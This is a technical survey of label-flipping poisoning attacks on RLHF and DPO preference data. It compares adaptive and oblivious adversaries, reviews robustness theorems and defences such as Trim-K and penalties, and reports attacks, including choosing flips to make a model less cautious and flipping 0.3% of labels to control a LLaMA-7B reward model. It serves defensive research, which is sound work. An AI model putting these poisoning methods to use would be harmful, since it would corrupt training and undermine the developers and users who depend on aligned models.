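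*Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2026) examines how much an adversary gains from seeing the data before corrupting it. The paper compares two adversaries who may each corrupt a share η of the data. The sample-adaptive adversary sees all m honest points and then changes up to ηm of them. The sample-oblivious adversary acts before any points are drawn. It replaces the honest distribution with a corrupted one that differs from it by at most η, and the learner receives independent draws from the corrupted distribution.

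For label flips, the sample-oblivious adversary's plan is a rule that gives each possible comparison and honest label a probability of being flipped, averaging at most η. Someone following such a rule can read the pair first, so a rater who flips every label favouring a cautious answer is sample-oblivious, as long as the decision doesn't depend on the rest of the dataset. If the ring agrees on a rule in advance, it fits this definition almost exactly, because random assignment gives each comparison a 1% chance of reaching it. The vendor is closer to the sample-adaptive adversary, although it sees only a quarter of the data.

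### Where seeing the sample helps

*On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2022) was the first systematic study of whether the two adversaries are equally powerful. It gives a simple algorithm that only the sample-adaptive adversary can fool. The algorithm accepts a dataset if the number of labels of one kind is a multiple of 100.

Suppose each of 100,000 independent honest labels is equally likely to favour the first answer or the second. The number favouring the first answer has a standard deviation of about 158, so the chance that it is a multiple of 100 is about 1%. A fixed rule for flipping labels can shift the average count, but it can't control the remainder when the count is divided by 100. An adversary who can count the labels needs at most 50 flips to reach a multiple of 100 and make the algorithm accept.

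The developer can undo this advantage by training on a random subsample drawn after the adversary has finished. In a subsample of 10,000, the count varies by about 47, so the chance of acceptance returns to about 1% whatever the adversary did to the full count.

Blanc, Lange and colleagues conjectured that subsampling works for every algorithm and every reasonable type of corruption, and proved it for adversaries who can only add points. They also proved that statistical query algorithms, which use the data only through averages and tolerate small errors in them, need no subsampling. As far as they knew, every algorithm shown to be robust to adversarial noise could be written in this form.

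### The subsampling theorem

Blanc and Valiant proved the conjecture. Take any algorithm that trains on n points. The developer collects a larger dataset of m points, lets the adversary corrupt it, and runs the same algorithm on n points drawn at random from it. If m is at least of order

n⁴(ln k)²/ε⁴,

then the sample-adaptive adversary can do no more than the sample-oblivious one, up to a difference of ε in the probability of any outcome. For example, if the original algorithm produces an acceptable model at least 95% of the time against every sample-oblivious adversary, the subsampled version does so at least 95% − ε of the time against every sample-adaptive one.

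Here k is the number of forms the adversary can give each data point, counting the honest one. If the adversary can only flip labels, k is 2 regardless of how long the prompts and answers are. k is far larger for a vendor who can also rewrite the answers. With two answers of 500 tokens each and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, ln k is about 11,500, compared with 0.69 for label flips, and the formula requires about 280 million times as much data.

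Blanc and Valiant explain that a sample-oblivious adversary can't always imitate a sample-adaptive one, which rules out the obvious way to prove the theorem. Suppose the honest labels are fair coin tosses and the adversary may change up to half of them. A sample-adaptive adversary can flip whichever label is less common, so the dataset ends up all heads or all tails, each half the time. A sample-oblivious adversary can't reproduce this, because its labels are independent draws from one distribution. Those draws match every time only if the distribution always gives the same label, and then it can't produce heads in one dataset and tails in another.

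But an adversary who tosses a coin and then commits to "always heads" or "always tails" produces exactly the same data. The main step of the proof is to show that, after subsampling, some random mix of sample-oblivious plans always comes within ε of what the sample-adaptive adversary does. Mixing gives no advantage, because if a mix makes the learner fail 10% of the time, at least one plan in it does so at least that often, and the sample-oblivious adversary could have chosen that plan.

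The proof finds the mix by revealing q random points of the corrupted dataset. These points show whatever pattern the adversary has created, just as a single label in the coin example determines the rest. Once they are known, the points in a small subsample are almost independent of one another, provided q is of order n²(ln k)/ε².

Revealing the points changes what the remaining data look like, so they might no longer be a corruption that the budget allows. However, q points carry at most q·ln k units of information about the honest values of the others. Spread over the whole dataset, that is negligible if m is at least of order n²q(ln k)/ε². Substituting q gives the formula in the theorem.

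### How much data the theorem needs

For n = 1,000, ε = 0.1 and label flips, the formula gives about 5 × 10¹⁵ comparisons, about 50 billion times the 100,000 in the running example. With ε = 0.5, those 100,000 comparisons support a subsample of about 11, or about 6 after including the constants from the proof. An ε of 0.5 also reduces a 95% guarantee to 45%.

The theorem shows that if an algorithm can learn something despite a sample-oblivious adversary who flips labels, then with enough data it can also learn it despite one who has seen the whole sample. But a developer who trains on all 100,000 comparisons can't use the theorem to determine whether the vendor gains anything from reading its 25,000 first.

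Blanc and Valiant suggest that practitioners try subsampling even if they can't tell which adversary they face. With preference data, training on a random tenth of the comparisons makes ordinary statistical error about three times larger and leaves the share of flipped labels about the same. In the earlier example, the vendor flipped 1,000 of the 1,800 labels that favoured a cautious answer over a reckless one, so the cautious answer won only 40% of the time. It would still win only about 40% of the time in the subsample.

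The vendor didn't need to see the sample for that attack. It could have decided beforehand to flip, with probability 5/9, each label that favoured the cautious answer, which would have produced 1,000 flips, give or take 30. Targeting a topic can do serious damage without adaptivity, so a developer shouldn't treat protection against sample-adaptive adversaries as protection against targeted flips.

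### Tasks where adaptivity costs more data

Blanc and Valiant show that some of the extra data is unavoidable, using the task of estimating how many different items a pool contains. Suppose the items are equally likely prompts and the adversary may delete half the data. A developer can estimate the pool's size from repeats. 2,000 draws would contain about 200 matching pairs if the pool held 10,000 prompts, but only about 2 if it held a million. A sample of roughly the square root of the pool's size is therefore enough, even if a sample-oblivious adversary deletes half the data. An adversary who sees the sample can delete the repeats, and then the developer needs a sample about as large as the pool.

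Seeing the sample thus raises the requirement from n to about n², even though the adversary can only keep or delete each point. The example involves deletions rather than label flips, but it suggests a limit on how much a theorem this general could be improved. If n² were enough for label flips, 100,000 comparisons would still support a subsample of only about 316.

The extra data needed to handle an adaptive adversary instead of an oblivious one varies greatly between tasks. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) studies how to test whether the mean of a bell-shaped distribution in many dimensions is zero. In some cases the sample has to grow from n to about n^(4/3), for example from 1,000 to 10,000. The paper also gives strong evidence that this gap disappears for algorithms that run in a reasonable time. *On the Learnability of Distribution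 Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (Lechner, Bie and Kamath, 2025) presents a more extreme case with infinitely many possible data points, where a finite sample is enough against a sample-oblivious adversary who adds points, but no amount of data is enough against a sample-adaptive one.

The task of deciding which of two known distributions produced the data is at the other extreme. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) finds that, once corruption is common enough relative to the difference between the distributions, this task requires similar amounts of data against either adversary, after a small adjustment to η.

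Fitting a reward model is probably closer to this last task than to counting repeats, because each training step depends on an average over many comparisons. This suggests that seeing the sample would help the vendor little, but doesn't prove it. The result for statistical queries requires an algorithm that still works when every average is slightly off, and training a large neural network may not meet that condition.

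### Keeping the dataset hidden

Blanc and Valiant conclude from their theorem that private data isn't much more robust than public data. Both adversaries in this comparison know the learning algorithm and the distribution of honest data, but only one can see the particular sample. Someone who knows what kinds of prompts a developer buys and how raters usually judge the answers already knows almost as much as the adversary who can't see the sample. The theorem doesn't measure the benefit of also hiding the algorithm and the distribution.

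The conclusion also depends on the developer subsampling from a very large dataset. If the developer trains on all the data, secrecy may still block attacks that an attacker must compute from the exact comparisons.

The developer has to keep the choice of subsample secret until the vendor has delivered its labels. The vendor would label about 2,500 of the 10,000 comparisons in the subsample. If it knew which ones, it could put all 1,000 of its flips there, raising the share of flipped labels in the training data from 1% to 10%.

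### Random targets and chosen targets

The ring corrupts whichever points it gets by chance, while the vendor chooses which points to corrupt. Learning theory has a similar distinction between malicious noise and nasty noise. Under malicious noise, the adversary gets each point with independent probability η and can replace those points with anything. Under nasty noise, the adversary reads the whole dataset and chooses about the same number of points to corrupt. Malicious noise doesn't match the ring exactly, because the ring can change only the label.

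*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains that a nasty adversary chooses which points to corrupt, so it can remove honest evidence as well as add false evidence, while a malicious adversary can corrupt only randomly selected points. If computing time is unlimited, the difference in achievable error is modest. For learners that don't randomise their predictions, earlier work put the lowest achievable error at η/(1 − η) with malicious noise and 2η with nasty noise, where η is the corruption rate. At 1% corruption, these errors are 1.01% and 2%.

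For algorithms that have to run in a reasonable time, the answer depends on whether they must work for every distribution of inputs. Blanc, Huang and colleagues prove that if they must, any problem they can solve with malicious noise is also solvable with nasty noise at the same rate, with slightly more error. For example, an error of 5% would become about 6% when η is 1%. This is because removing honest points has the same effect as changing the distribution of inputs, which such a learner can already handle.

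If the learner only has to work for one known distribution, the gap between malicious and nasty noise can be arbitrarily large. For any ratio, such as 100, there is a problem that can be solved efficiently with malicious noise at some rate but not with nasty noise at a hundredth of that rate. The proof relies on a standard cryptographic assumption and uses a problem in which the labels of some inputs contain a hidden secret key.

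1. Many inputs carry each bit of the key, and only a few of the bits are 1.
2. A malicious adversary can add false copies of an input, but the honest copies remain. The learner sees the contradiction, marks that bit as unknown, and recovers the key from the other bits with an error-correcting code.
3. A nasty adversary can change every 1 to 0, which removes the contradictions along with the key.
4. Without the key, the labels of all the other inputs look random.

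Blanc, Huang and colleagues call this problem artificial. They also show that the gap shrinks to a factor of two for algorithms that ignore contradictory examples, meaning that adding the same input twice with opposite labels never changes the result. The usual way of fitting a Bradley–Terry reward model doesn't ignore them, because opposite labels on the same pair pull the estimated reward difference towards zero.

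A larger obstacle to applying these results to RLHF is that they assume each input has one correct label. Honest raters often disagree, so contradictory labels aren't a sign of an adversary. The results do suggest that random assignment remains useful when the dataset is fixed, but they don't show how useful it is for preference labels.

### Guarantees for RLHF on a fixed dataset

Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, prove guarantees for preference data directly. Their attacker inspects the finished dataset and changes up to a share η of the comparisons, including both answers and labels. This covers the vendor and the ring without a subsampling argument. They call the model Huber contamination, a name that Blanc and Valiant use for a sample-oblivious adversary who only adds points, and Yang and colleagues list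 an earlier version of the work among defences against random noise. The attacker's definition is a better guide than either classification, and it describes a sample-adaptive adversary.

The method first looks for the reward weights and the subset of (1 − η)m comparisons that fit each other best. It alternates between fitting the weights and dropping the share η of comparisons that fit worst. In the running example, it would drop 1,000 comparisons, but not necessarily the flipped ones, since many honest labels also favour the lower-reward answer. It is most likely to drop a flipped comparison when one answer is clearly better.

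When the data leave some reward weights uncertain, the method keeps a set of plausible weights. It then looks for the policy with the best worst-case result over that set, relative to a reference policy.

The guarantees depend on coverage, how well the comparisons represent the features that matter. If few comparisons involve medical advice, flipping a few of them can distort what the model learns about it. The table shows how much data the theorems require and how the loss depends on η, for single answers with 100 features and 1% corruption. It omits constants, logarithms and the measures of coverage.

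| Coverage of the data | Loss grows with | Value at η = 1% | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pairs differ enough along every feature direction | η·exp(√ln(1/η)) | 0.09 | At least 1 million |
| The pairs differ enough wherever the target policy does | η^(1/4) | 0.32 | 10¹⁶ |
| As above, with a stronger condition on the target policy's average features | √η | 0.10 | 10¹² |

The running example has too little data for any of them. The factors that multiply these values are also large. In the last row, the factor is d^(3/2), or 1,000. This gives a loss of about 100, but the largest possible loss under the paper's assumptions is 20.

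Another problem with the guarantee in the first row is that it can't apply at 1% corruption. It requires the average squared difference between the two answers to be at least 5η, or 0.05, in every direction. But the paper scales the features so that the squared distance between two answers is at most 4, which spread evenly over 100 directions gives only 0.04 in each. Even with ideal data, the theorem can't cover more than 0.8% corruption, or 800 flips. This limit is proportional to 1/d, much as it was for linear bandits.

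Mandal and colleagues assume that rewards are weighted sums of known features, and their experiments use a simulated grid world, not a language model. In *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of attacker for problems with several decision-makers. They keep the linear assumption partly because they know of no robust way to fit more general reward models to corrupted preferences.

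Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, consider an attacker who inspects the samples but can change only the labels, which is closer to a rater or a vendor's manager. They cover ordinary RLHF and DPO, again with linear models, and criticise the 2024 version of Mandal and colleagues' work for weak bounds and gaps in the proofs. For DPO with random flips, their error bound shrinks as 1/√n, compared with n^(−1/4) in an earlier analysis. With 100,000 comparisons, these are about 0.003 and 0.06, ignoring constants. This improvement is for random flips, so we can infer little from it about the vendor.

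Zhou and colleagues also find that the order of events matters when a developer protects raters' privacy by flipping some labels at random. Suppose the developer flips 25% of the labels, then applies a correction that doubles any shift in an answer's win rate. If an adversary lowers the win rate by one percentage point before the random flips, the flips halve that shift and the correction restores it to one point. If the adversary acts after the random flips, the correction doubles the shift to two points. A vendor that adds the privacy noise itself and then alters labels can therefore do twice as much damage as a rater who lies before the noise is added, while changing the same number of labels.

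## Judging what knowledge of the data or the model adds

The guarantees for fixed datasets cover an attacker who has read every comparison. Few people who handle labels can do that, so a developer also needs to know how much more harm an informed attacker can do than an uninformed one with the same number of label flips. A short calculation partly answers this for one class of models.

### What a flipped label does to training

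DPO changes the model's parameters θ in small steps. Each step goes against the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. In a log-linear policy, the probability of an answer is proportional to exp(θ·ψ), where ψ is a fixed list of features of the prompt and answer. For one comparison, let v be the winner's features minus the loser's, and let z be the expression inside σ in the DPO loss. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, prove that flipping the label shifts the gradient by βv, whatever the current parameters are:

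1. With the honest label, the loss is −log σ(z) and its gradient is β(σ(z) − 1)v.
2. A flip reverses the signs of z and v. The gradient becomes β(σ(−z) − 1)(−v), which equals βσ(z)v because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z).
3. The difference is βσ(z)v − β(σ(z) − 1)v = βv.

Suppose β is 1 and the model already favours the honest winner, with z = 2. The gradient is −0.12v with the honest label and 0.88v with the flipped one. If the model favours the loser instead, with z = −2, the gradients are −0.88v and 0.12v. Flipping the label changes the gradient by v in both cases.

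In this class of models, watching the training run doesn't help an attacker choose which labels to flip, because the effect of a flip depends on the features of the two answers, which are fixed before training starts. A similar identity holds for a reward model that is a weighted sum of features, so the point also applies to ordinary RLHF.

An attacker who wants to produce one particular model needs to know more. The shifts from the flipped labels must cancel the gradient that the honest data would give at the target, and computing that gradient requires all the comparisons and all the honest labels. If every answer's feature vector has length at most 1, each flip shifts the gradient by at most 2β, so the attacker needs at least as many flips as the length of the honest-data gradient divided by 2β, however much they know.

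Yang and colleagues also give conditions under which no attack with K flips can succeed. One rules out an attack if the required shift is larger than √K times the spectral norm of all the possible shifts, which measures how strongly they can reinforce each other. This condition doesn't help much in the running example. If β is 1 and the 100,000 shifts have length 1 and spread evenly over 100 directions, the spectral norm is about 32, so the condition limits 1,000 flips to a total shift of about 1,000. Adding up the lengths of 1,000 shifts gives the same limit.

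### The value of reading the pairs and of choosing among them

Because each flip has a fixed effect, we can compare attackers in the running example. Suppose the attacker wants a less cautious model and one feature measures caution. In the honest labels, the winner's lead over the loser on this feature follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Flipping a label where the winner leads by 2 pushes the model away from caution twice as hard as flipping one where it leads by 1.

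| Attacker | Labels flipped | Total push away from caution |
|---|---|---|
| Flips 1,000 labels at random | 1,000 | 0, give or take 32 |
| The ring, reading its 1,000 pairs | About 500 | 400 |
| The vendor, choosing from its 25,000 | 1,000 | 2,150 |
| An employee, choosing from all 100,000 | 1,000 | 2,670 |

The ring leaves about half its labels unchanged because they already favour the less cautious answer. The vendor pushes more than five times as hard as the ring, partly because it flips twice as many labels and partly because it can choose the most lopsided pairs. Access to the other 75,000 comparisons would increase the vendor's push by only about a quarter.

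The calculation favors all three informed attackers by assuming they can judge caution exactly as the model's feature measures it. A rater can tell which of two answers is more cautious by reading them, but probably can't tell a lead of 1.5 from a lead of 2. This imprecision matters more to the vendor, whose advantage comes from ranking the pairs.

### Random flips beside chosen flips

In their later paper on defences, Yang and colleagues tested random and chosen label flips on the same 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), a dataset drawn from Reddit. They used a log-linear policy with 384 features from a small, frozen text model. Each attack flipped 30% of the labels, which they call a severe stress test rather than an estimate of what happens in practice. They measured how far the resulting policy was from one trained on the honest labels, using the Kullback–Leibler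 (KL) divergence over 100 candidate answers per prompt, where 0 means the attack changed nothing.

Random flips produced an average distance of 0.041 over ten runs. Flipping the labels with the largest possible effect on the gradient raised it to 0.155. A targeted attack, with flips chosen to push the model towards a particular bad policy, reached 0.289.

The second attack requires knowing only the features, because the length of v is the same whichever answer won. The targeted attack also requires knowing the honest labels and the policy that training on them would have produced. Knowing the features therefore made the distance almost four times as large, and knowing everything else nearly doubled it again. These ratios somewhat overstate the difference between the attacks, because for small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the parameters. A sevenfold distance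 corresponds to a parameter change about 2.7 times as large. The distance also doesn't measure how much worse the policy's answers are.

Random flips do little partly because the two answers had identical features in 22% of the comparisons, so flipping those labels had no effect. The features were probably identical because the text model read only the first 256 tokens of each prompt and answer combined, and a long prompt could take up all of them.

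### Removing the most influential comparisons

A developer can also calculate the length of each shift without knowing which labels are false. Yang and colleagues use this in a defence called Trim-K, which gives each comparison a score of β times the length of v, removes the K comparisons with the highest scores, and trains on the rest. Its guarantee holds only if K is at least the number of flipped labels.

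Let S be the sum of the K highest scores and δ the next highest score. With N comparisons, the gradient under attack differs from the honest one by at most

(Kδ + S)/N + Kδ/(N − K).

The first part accounts for the honest information that trimming discards, and the second for the flipped labels that remain. The curvature of the loss measures how strongly the data constrain the parameters. Dividing the total by this curvature gives a limit on how far the final parameters can move, however long training lasts. The limit holds only if training stays within a bounded region around the reference policy.

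The bound doesn't show that trimming is worthwhile. Suppose the developer removes 1,000 of 100,000 comparisons, the removed ones have an average score of 1.6, and δ is 1.4. The first part of the bound is then 0.030 and the second 0.014, for a total of 0.044, whereas without any defence 1,000 flips can shift the average gradient by at most S/N, or 0.016. A sharper version of the theorem replaces the first part with the actual change that trimming makes to the honest gradient. Even if that change were zero, the limit would fall only from 0.016 to 0.014. Trimming can greatly reduce the worst-case shift only if a few comparisons have much higher scores than the rest. Yang and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't rank the methods.

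They also tested a version with a penalty for moving away from the reference parameters. The table shows distances from the honestly trained policy on SHP, again with 30% of labels flipped. The second row is for a DPO version of the earlier correction for random flips.

| Training method | Random flips | Highest-impact flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with a correction for random flips | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
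| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| DPO with a penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with a penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

The correction removes three quarters of the damage from random flips but makes the targeted attack almost four times as damaging. A developer who tested it only on random flips would have chosen the worst method in the table against an informed attacker. Trim-K does very well when the attacker flips exactly the comparisons that Trim-K removes. In the targeted attack, only 42% of the flipped labels were among those comparisons, and Trim-K did worse than ordinary DPO.

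The targeted attack gave similar results on smaller samples of 6,000 comparisons from SHP and two other preference datasets, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. The distances for these samples cover two answers per prompt instead of 100, so they aren't comparable with the ones above.

| Dataset | Labels flipped | DPO | Trim-K | DPO with a penalty | Trim-K with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 5% | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
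| SHP | 30% | 0.110 | 0.126 | 0.043 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 5% | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 30% | 0.120 | 0.150 | 0.072 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback | 5% | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.023 | 0.024 |
| UltraFeedback | 30% | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.032 | 0.030 |

Trim-K alone never beats ordinary DPO in these experiments. With 30% of labels flipped, nearly all the improvement comes from the penalty rather than from trimming. With 5% flipped, the penalty moves the policy further from the honest one than the attack does. The ring and the vendor can flip only 1%, so these results give a developer facing them no reason to use either defence.

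Another test compared removing the highest-scoring comparisons with removing the same number at random, keeping the penalty in both cases. Removing the highest-scoring ones worked better against both kinds of chosen flips. When the flips were random, or there were none, random removal left the policy closer to the honest one. Trim-K therefore defends against people who can tell which comparisons are influential, but does worse than random removal if nobody can.

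### Policies that are not log-linear

In a neural network that learns its own features, the shift from a flip is β times the difference between the gradients of log π for the two answers. This shift changes as the parameters change, so the comparisons that are most influential at the start of training may not be the most influential later. Knowing the model's current state could therefore help an adversary.

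Yang and colleagues tried this on 6,000 SHP comparisons with a very small network, which had eight hidden units on top of frozen features. The attack chose which 30% of comparisons to flip before training began. It still worked, with a distance of 0.213 under ordinary DPO. Trim-K alone raised the distance to 0.297, but Trim-K with the penalty reduced it to 0.115. Recalculating the scores every 500 steps reduced it further, to 0.106. This improvement of about 8% suggests that the ranking of comparisons changed only modestly during training, though a large language model could behave differently.

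An attacker could react to these changes only if the developer keeps buying labels while the model is being trained.

### Getting the same effect from fewer flips

An attacker can also use knowledge to flip fewer labels. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* works out the smallest number of flips needed to reach a chosen reward function when the reward is a weighted sum of n fixed features. The labels then affect the fitted reward only through n totals, each the sum of one feature over all the winning answers, so two sets of labels with the same totals produce the same reward model.

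Suppose one feature is length. Flipping three labels so that an answer 100 words longer wins each time raises the total by 300 words. A single flip does the same if the new winner is 300 words longer and the other features change by the same amounts overall. When there are far more comparisons than features, an attacker has many such substitutes, so redundant data reduces the number of flips an attack needs. In tests on synthetic data, this reduction appeared once there were about five times as many comparisons as features, and the running example has 1,000 times as many.

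The attacker in the theorem sees the whole labelled dataset and the victim's features, and can change any label. An attacker doesn't need to see the whole dataset to reduce the number of labels it flips. A vendor that already has a plan for its own 25,000 comparisons can use those comparisons alone to look for a plan with the same totals and fewer flips. It would need everyone else's data to work out exactly which reward model the developer will end up with.

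The theory also suggests that the attacker can plan with a different feature model from the victim's, provided the attacker's features can express everything the victim's can. Matching the totals on the attacker's features then also matches them on the victim's, so the plan still works, though it may use more flips than necessary. If the victim's features capture something that the attacker's miss, a plan that looks equivalent to the attacker may have a different effect on the victim.

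None of the experiments plans an attack with another model's features. The closest one plans the attack with a language model's initial features, then trains the whole model with DPO, which changes those features. The starting plan flipped 5% of the labels and came from RankPoison, a method Wang, Wu and colleagues proposed in 2023. RankPoison flips labels to make a model's answers longer while changing other qualities as little as possible. The table shows how many of those flips the new method avoided and how much longer the answers were than those of a model trained on the original labels.

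| Dataset and model | Flips saved | Extra length, RankPoison | Extra length, fewer flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 13% | 44% | 40% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama 2 7B | 11% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama 2 13B | 8% | 25% | 37% |
| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 30% | 55% | 27% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama 2 7B | 30% | 108% | 87% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama 2 13B | 20% | 163% | 127% |

On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety comparisons, the method needed slightly fewer flips, with little or no loss of effect. The larger savings on HH-RLHF came with a larger loss of effect. Phi-3.5-mini lost half the extra length for 30% fewer flips, and for the 13B model the effect fell by about the same proportion as the number of flips. The Llama figures for HH-RLHF are noisy, with standard errors of 36 and 55 percentage points for the original attack. On a third dataset, which had fewer comparisons than the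 models had features, the method saved no flips, as the theory predicts.

The paper concludes that models with more features are more robust to label flips. This is compatible with the bandit bounds, in which extra features made the guarantees worse, because the two results measure different things. The bandit bounds concern the most a learner could lose while it is still finding out which answers are good, whereas this result concerns how many labels an attacker must flip in a finished dataset to produce one exact reward function. Extra features give that attacker more totals to match, but they don't make it harder for an attacker who doesn't need a specific outcome to cause damage.

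### Full and limited knowledge in attacks on reward models

Wu and colleagues vary the attacker's knowledge more directly. An attacker with full knowledge of the data sees every comparison, and one with limited knowledge can see and flip only some of them. An attacker with full knowledge of the model knows its architecture, but not the random numbers that training starts from. The attacker tries to make the reward model rank a chosen answer higher or lower than the alternatives.

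In the most striking result, the attacker flipped 0.3% of the labels, about 90, in the 30,000 PKU-SafeRLHF comparisons used to train a reward model based on LLaMA-7B. The attack succeeded 100% of the time, whether it promoted the answer that a reward model trained on clean labels scored lowest or demoted the one it scored highest. Accuracy on test data hardly changed, so a developer who monitored only accuracy would have missed the attack. When Wu and colleagues used poisoned reward models for RLHF, flipping 1% of labels made the final model choose a target answer 93% of the time, up from less than 1%.

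These figures measure control over one answer, not general damage to the model. Wu and colleagues attribute the result to the dataset's limited range of prompts and answers, because of which many comparisons contain answers very similar to the target. The attacker can find those comparisons and flip their labels. The ring couldn't, because if 90 comparisons mattered, it would receive about one of them, while the vendor would receive about 22. In the LLaMA-7B experiment, which Wu and colleagues ran only once, the attacker also had either the model's own features or a reward model trained on clean data.

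Their other experiments suggest that secrecy about the model offers little protection. In simulated robot tasks, attackers who didn't know the architecture did essentially as well as those who did. In Atari games, a simple method that flips the comparisons most similar to the target did about as well as the best gradient-based method. One version of this simple method measures similarity from the answers and needs no information about the model. On Amazon product reviews, the simple methods did better than the gradient-based ones, succeeding 60–70% of the time with 1% of labels flipped and 100% of the time with 5%.

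Attacks on the robot tasks and games weakened fairly gradually as the attacker knew less of the data. Similarly, in the running example, seeing all 100,000 comparisons instead of 25,000 increased the attacker's push by only about a quarter. A developer gains more by controlling who labels which comparisons than by hiding the architecture or other vendors' data.

The product-review experiments also cast some doubt on how far the log-linear theory applies. Attackers needed to flip 10% of the labels to reach 100% success against a linear reward model, but only 5% against a small neural network. Calculations based on linear models may therefore underestimate how vulnerable a real reward model is.

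Defences from other areas of machine learning didn't reliably help. Wu and colleagues tried removing unusual comparisons, removing the ones that fit worst, and adding random noise to the labels and then correcting for it. When an attacker flipped 10% of the labels on the product reviews, the noise method reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to about 60% for promotion and 40% for demotion. None of the defences they tried on the LLaMA-7B reward model made much difference, even when the attacker flipped only 0.3% of the labels.

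They recommend spreading the work over many annotators and taking a majority vote. The larger safety dataset they drew on had about 330,000 question-answer pairs from only 70 annotators, so four malicious people could have corrupted nearly 6% of it.

The language models in these experiments are old. RankPoison still lengthened answers when Phi-3.5-mini (2024) and Llama 2 (2023) were trained with DPO. The 0.3% result comes only from LLaMA-7B, and the 2026 papers by Yang and colleagues use small policies on frozen features instead of training a language model. These experiments are good evidence about how label flips work, but the exact percentages may not carry over to a current model.

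### Matching a robustness test to a rater

A claim that a method withstands 5% label flips means little to a developer who doesn't know how the attacker chose which labels to flip. The table compares the main tests with the roles in the earlier table, which shows what raters and vendors can see.

| Test | What the attacker could use | Closest role |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips by Yang and colleagues | Nothing | Careless raters |
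| Limited data in Wu and colleagues | Part of the dataset, with free choice within it | Data vendor |
| LLaMA-7B attack by Wu and colleagues | Every comparison, and the model's features or a clean reward model | Employee with access to training |
| Fewest flips in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* | Every comparison and label, and the model's features | Employee with access to training |
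| Targeted flips by Yang and colleagues | As above, plus the policy that honest training would produce | Employee with access to training |

A vendor has more of the employee's knowledge if the developer starts from a model with public weights, because the vendor can then calculate the starting features for its own comparisons. But the vendor still can't flip anyone else's labels.

No test in the table matches a group of contractors, who can read each pair but can't choose which pairs they get. Random flips underestimate what such a group could do, and the attacks with full knowledge overestimate it. To simulate the ring, a developer could draw 1,000 comparisons at random and flip the ones where an honest rater would prefer the answer the ring dislikes. To simulate the vendor, the developer could select the 1,000 most damaging flips from a batch of 25,000, using only features an outsider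 could obtain. Comparing both tests with 1,000 random flips would show how much of the harm comes from reading the pairs and how much from choosing among them.

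## Allowing for raters who see successive versions of the model

In the experiments with chosen flips, the attacker settled on a plan before training began. But many developers collect labels in rounds, so raters can see how the model has changed and adapt. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual steps. In each round, the developer draws prompts, has the current policy write two answers to each, and asks raters which is better. The developer then refits the reward model to all the labels collected so far and uses it to update the policy for the next round. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) names Claude and the Llama models as systems trained in rounds.

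From the second round on, raters judge answers from a model that their earlier labels helped to train. If the developer updates the model R times, raters can react to what it has learned at most R − 1 times, because the last update comes after the last label. If the developer collects all the labels before updating the model, there is only one update and raters have no chance to react. If the developer in the running example collected the 100,000 comparisons in four batches of 25,000 and updated the model after each, raters would have three chances.

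The bandit bounds allow for raters who react after every label, but updating less often doesn't improve the worst case. The elimination algorithm of Liu and colleagues updates only about 17 times in 100,000 rounds, and its bound for the vendor is still dC. The fixed rule for hiding the best option also works no matter how rarely the learner updates. Limiting updates can therefore prevent only the extra damage that raters do by watching the learner.

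### How early labels shape later comparisons

Flipped labels in an early round can also reduce the honest evidence in later rounds. Suppose 500 comparisons in each batch of 25,000 use prompts that the model answers either cautiously or recklessly. Honest raters can teach the model to prefer caution only when a pair contains one answer of each kind. If the model writes the two answers independently and each is cautious with probability p, the expected number of such pairs is 500 × 2p(1 − p).

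With p at 50%, a batch has 250 mixed pairs. If early flips push p down to 10%, the next batch has 90, and at 1% it has about 10. Honest raters then have few chances to reverse the change, and an adversary needs few flips to stop them. The early flips also stay in the dataset, so they affect every later reward model unless the developer finds and removes them.

None of this requires the adversary to react to changes in the model. A group of malicious raters who always prefer the reckless answer would start the same process without noticing any change.

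### What a new version reveals

A new version gives raters more samples of the model's behaviour. Suppose a group wants to know whether the new version recommends a certain bank more often than the previous one, which did so in about 10% of its answers. With four batches, the ring sees about 500 answers per batch and the vendor 12,500. If the prompts are similar each time and the answers are independent, the measured change between two versions has a standard error of 1.9 percentage points for the ring and 0.4 for the vendor, so the ring could detect a change of about 4 points and the vendor one of about 0.8. If the model is public, both can ask it as many questions as they like.

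A rater can't tell from the samples why the model changed, since other people's labels, new training data or a different algorithm could all have caused the same change. The rater also can't use the samples to determine the weights, the order of the data or how uncertain the reward model is about an answer.

The way the developer chooses pairs can reveal some of that uncertainty. In one method tested in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), the model writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the algorithm picks the pair on which 100 versions of the reward model's final layers disagree most. For a question about the sentiment of a comment, the pair with the most disagreement was "positive" and "Neutral", and the pair with the least was two ways of saying "positive". A rater who knows the method can infer that the reward model's uncertainty is higher for the chosen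 pair than for the other 119 possible pairs, but not how high it is.

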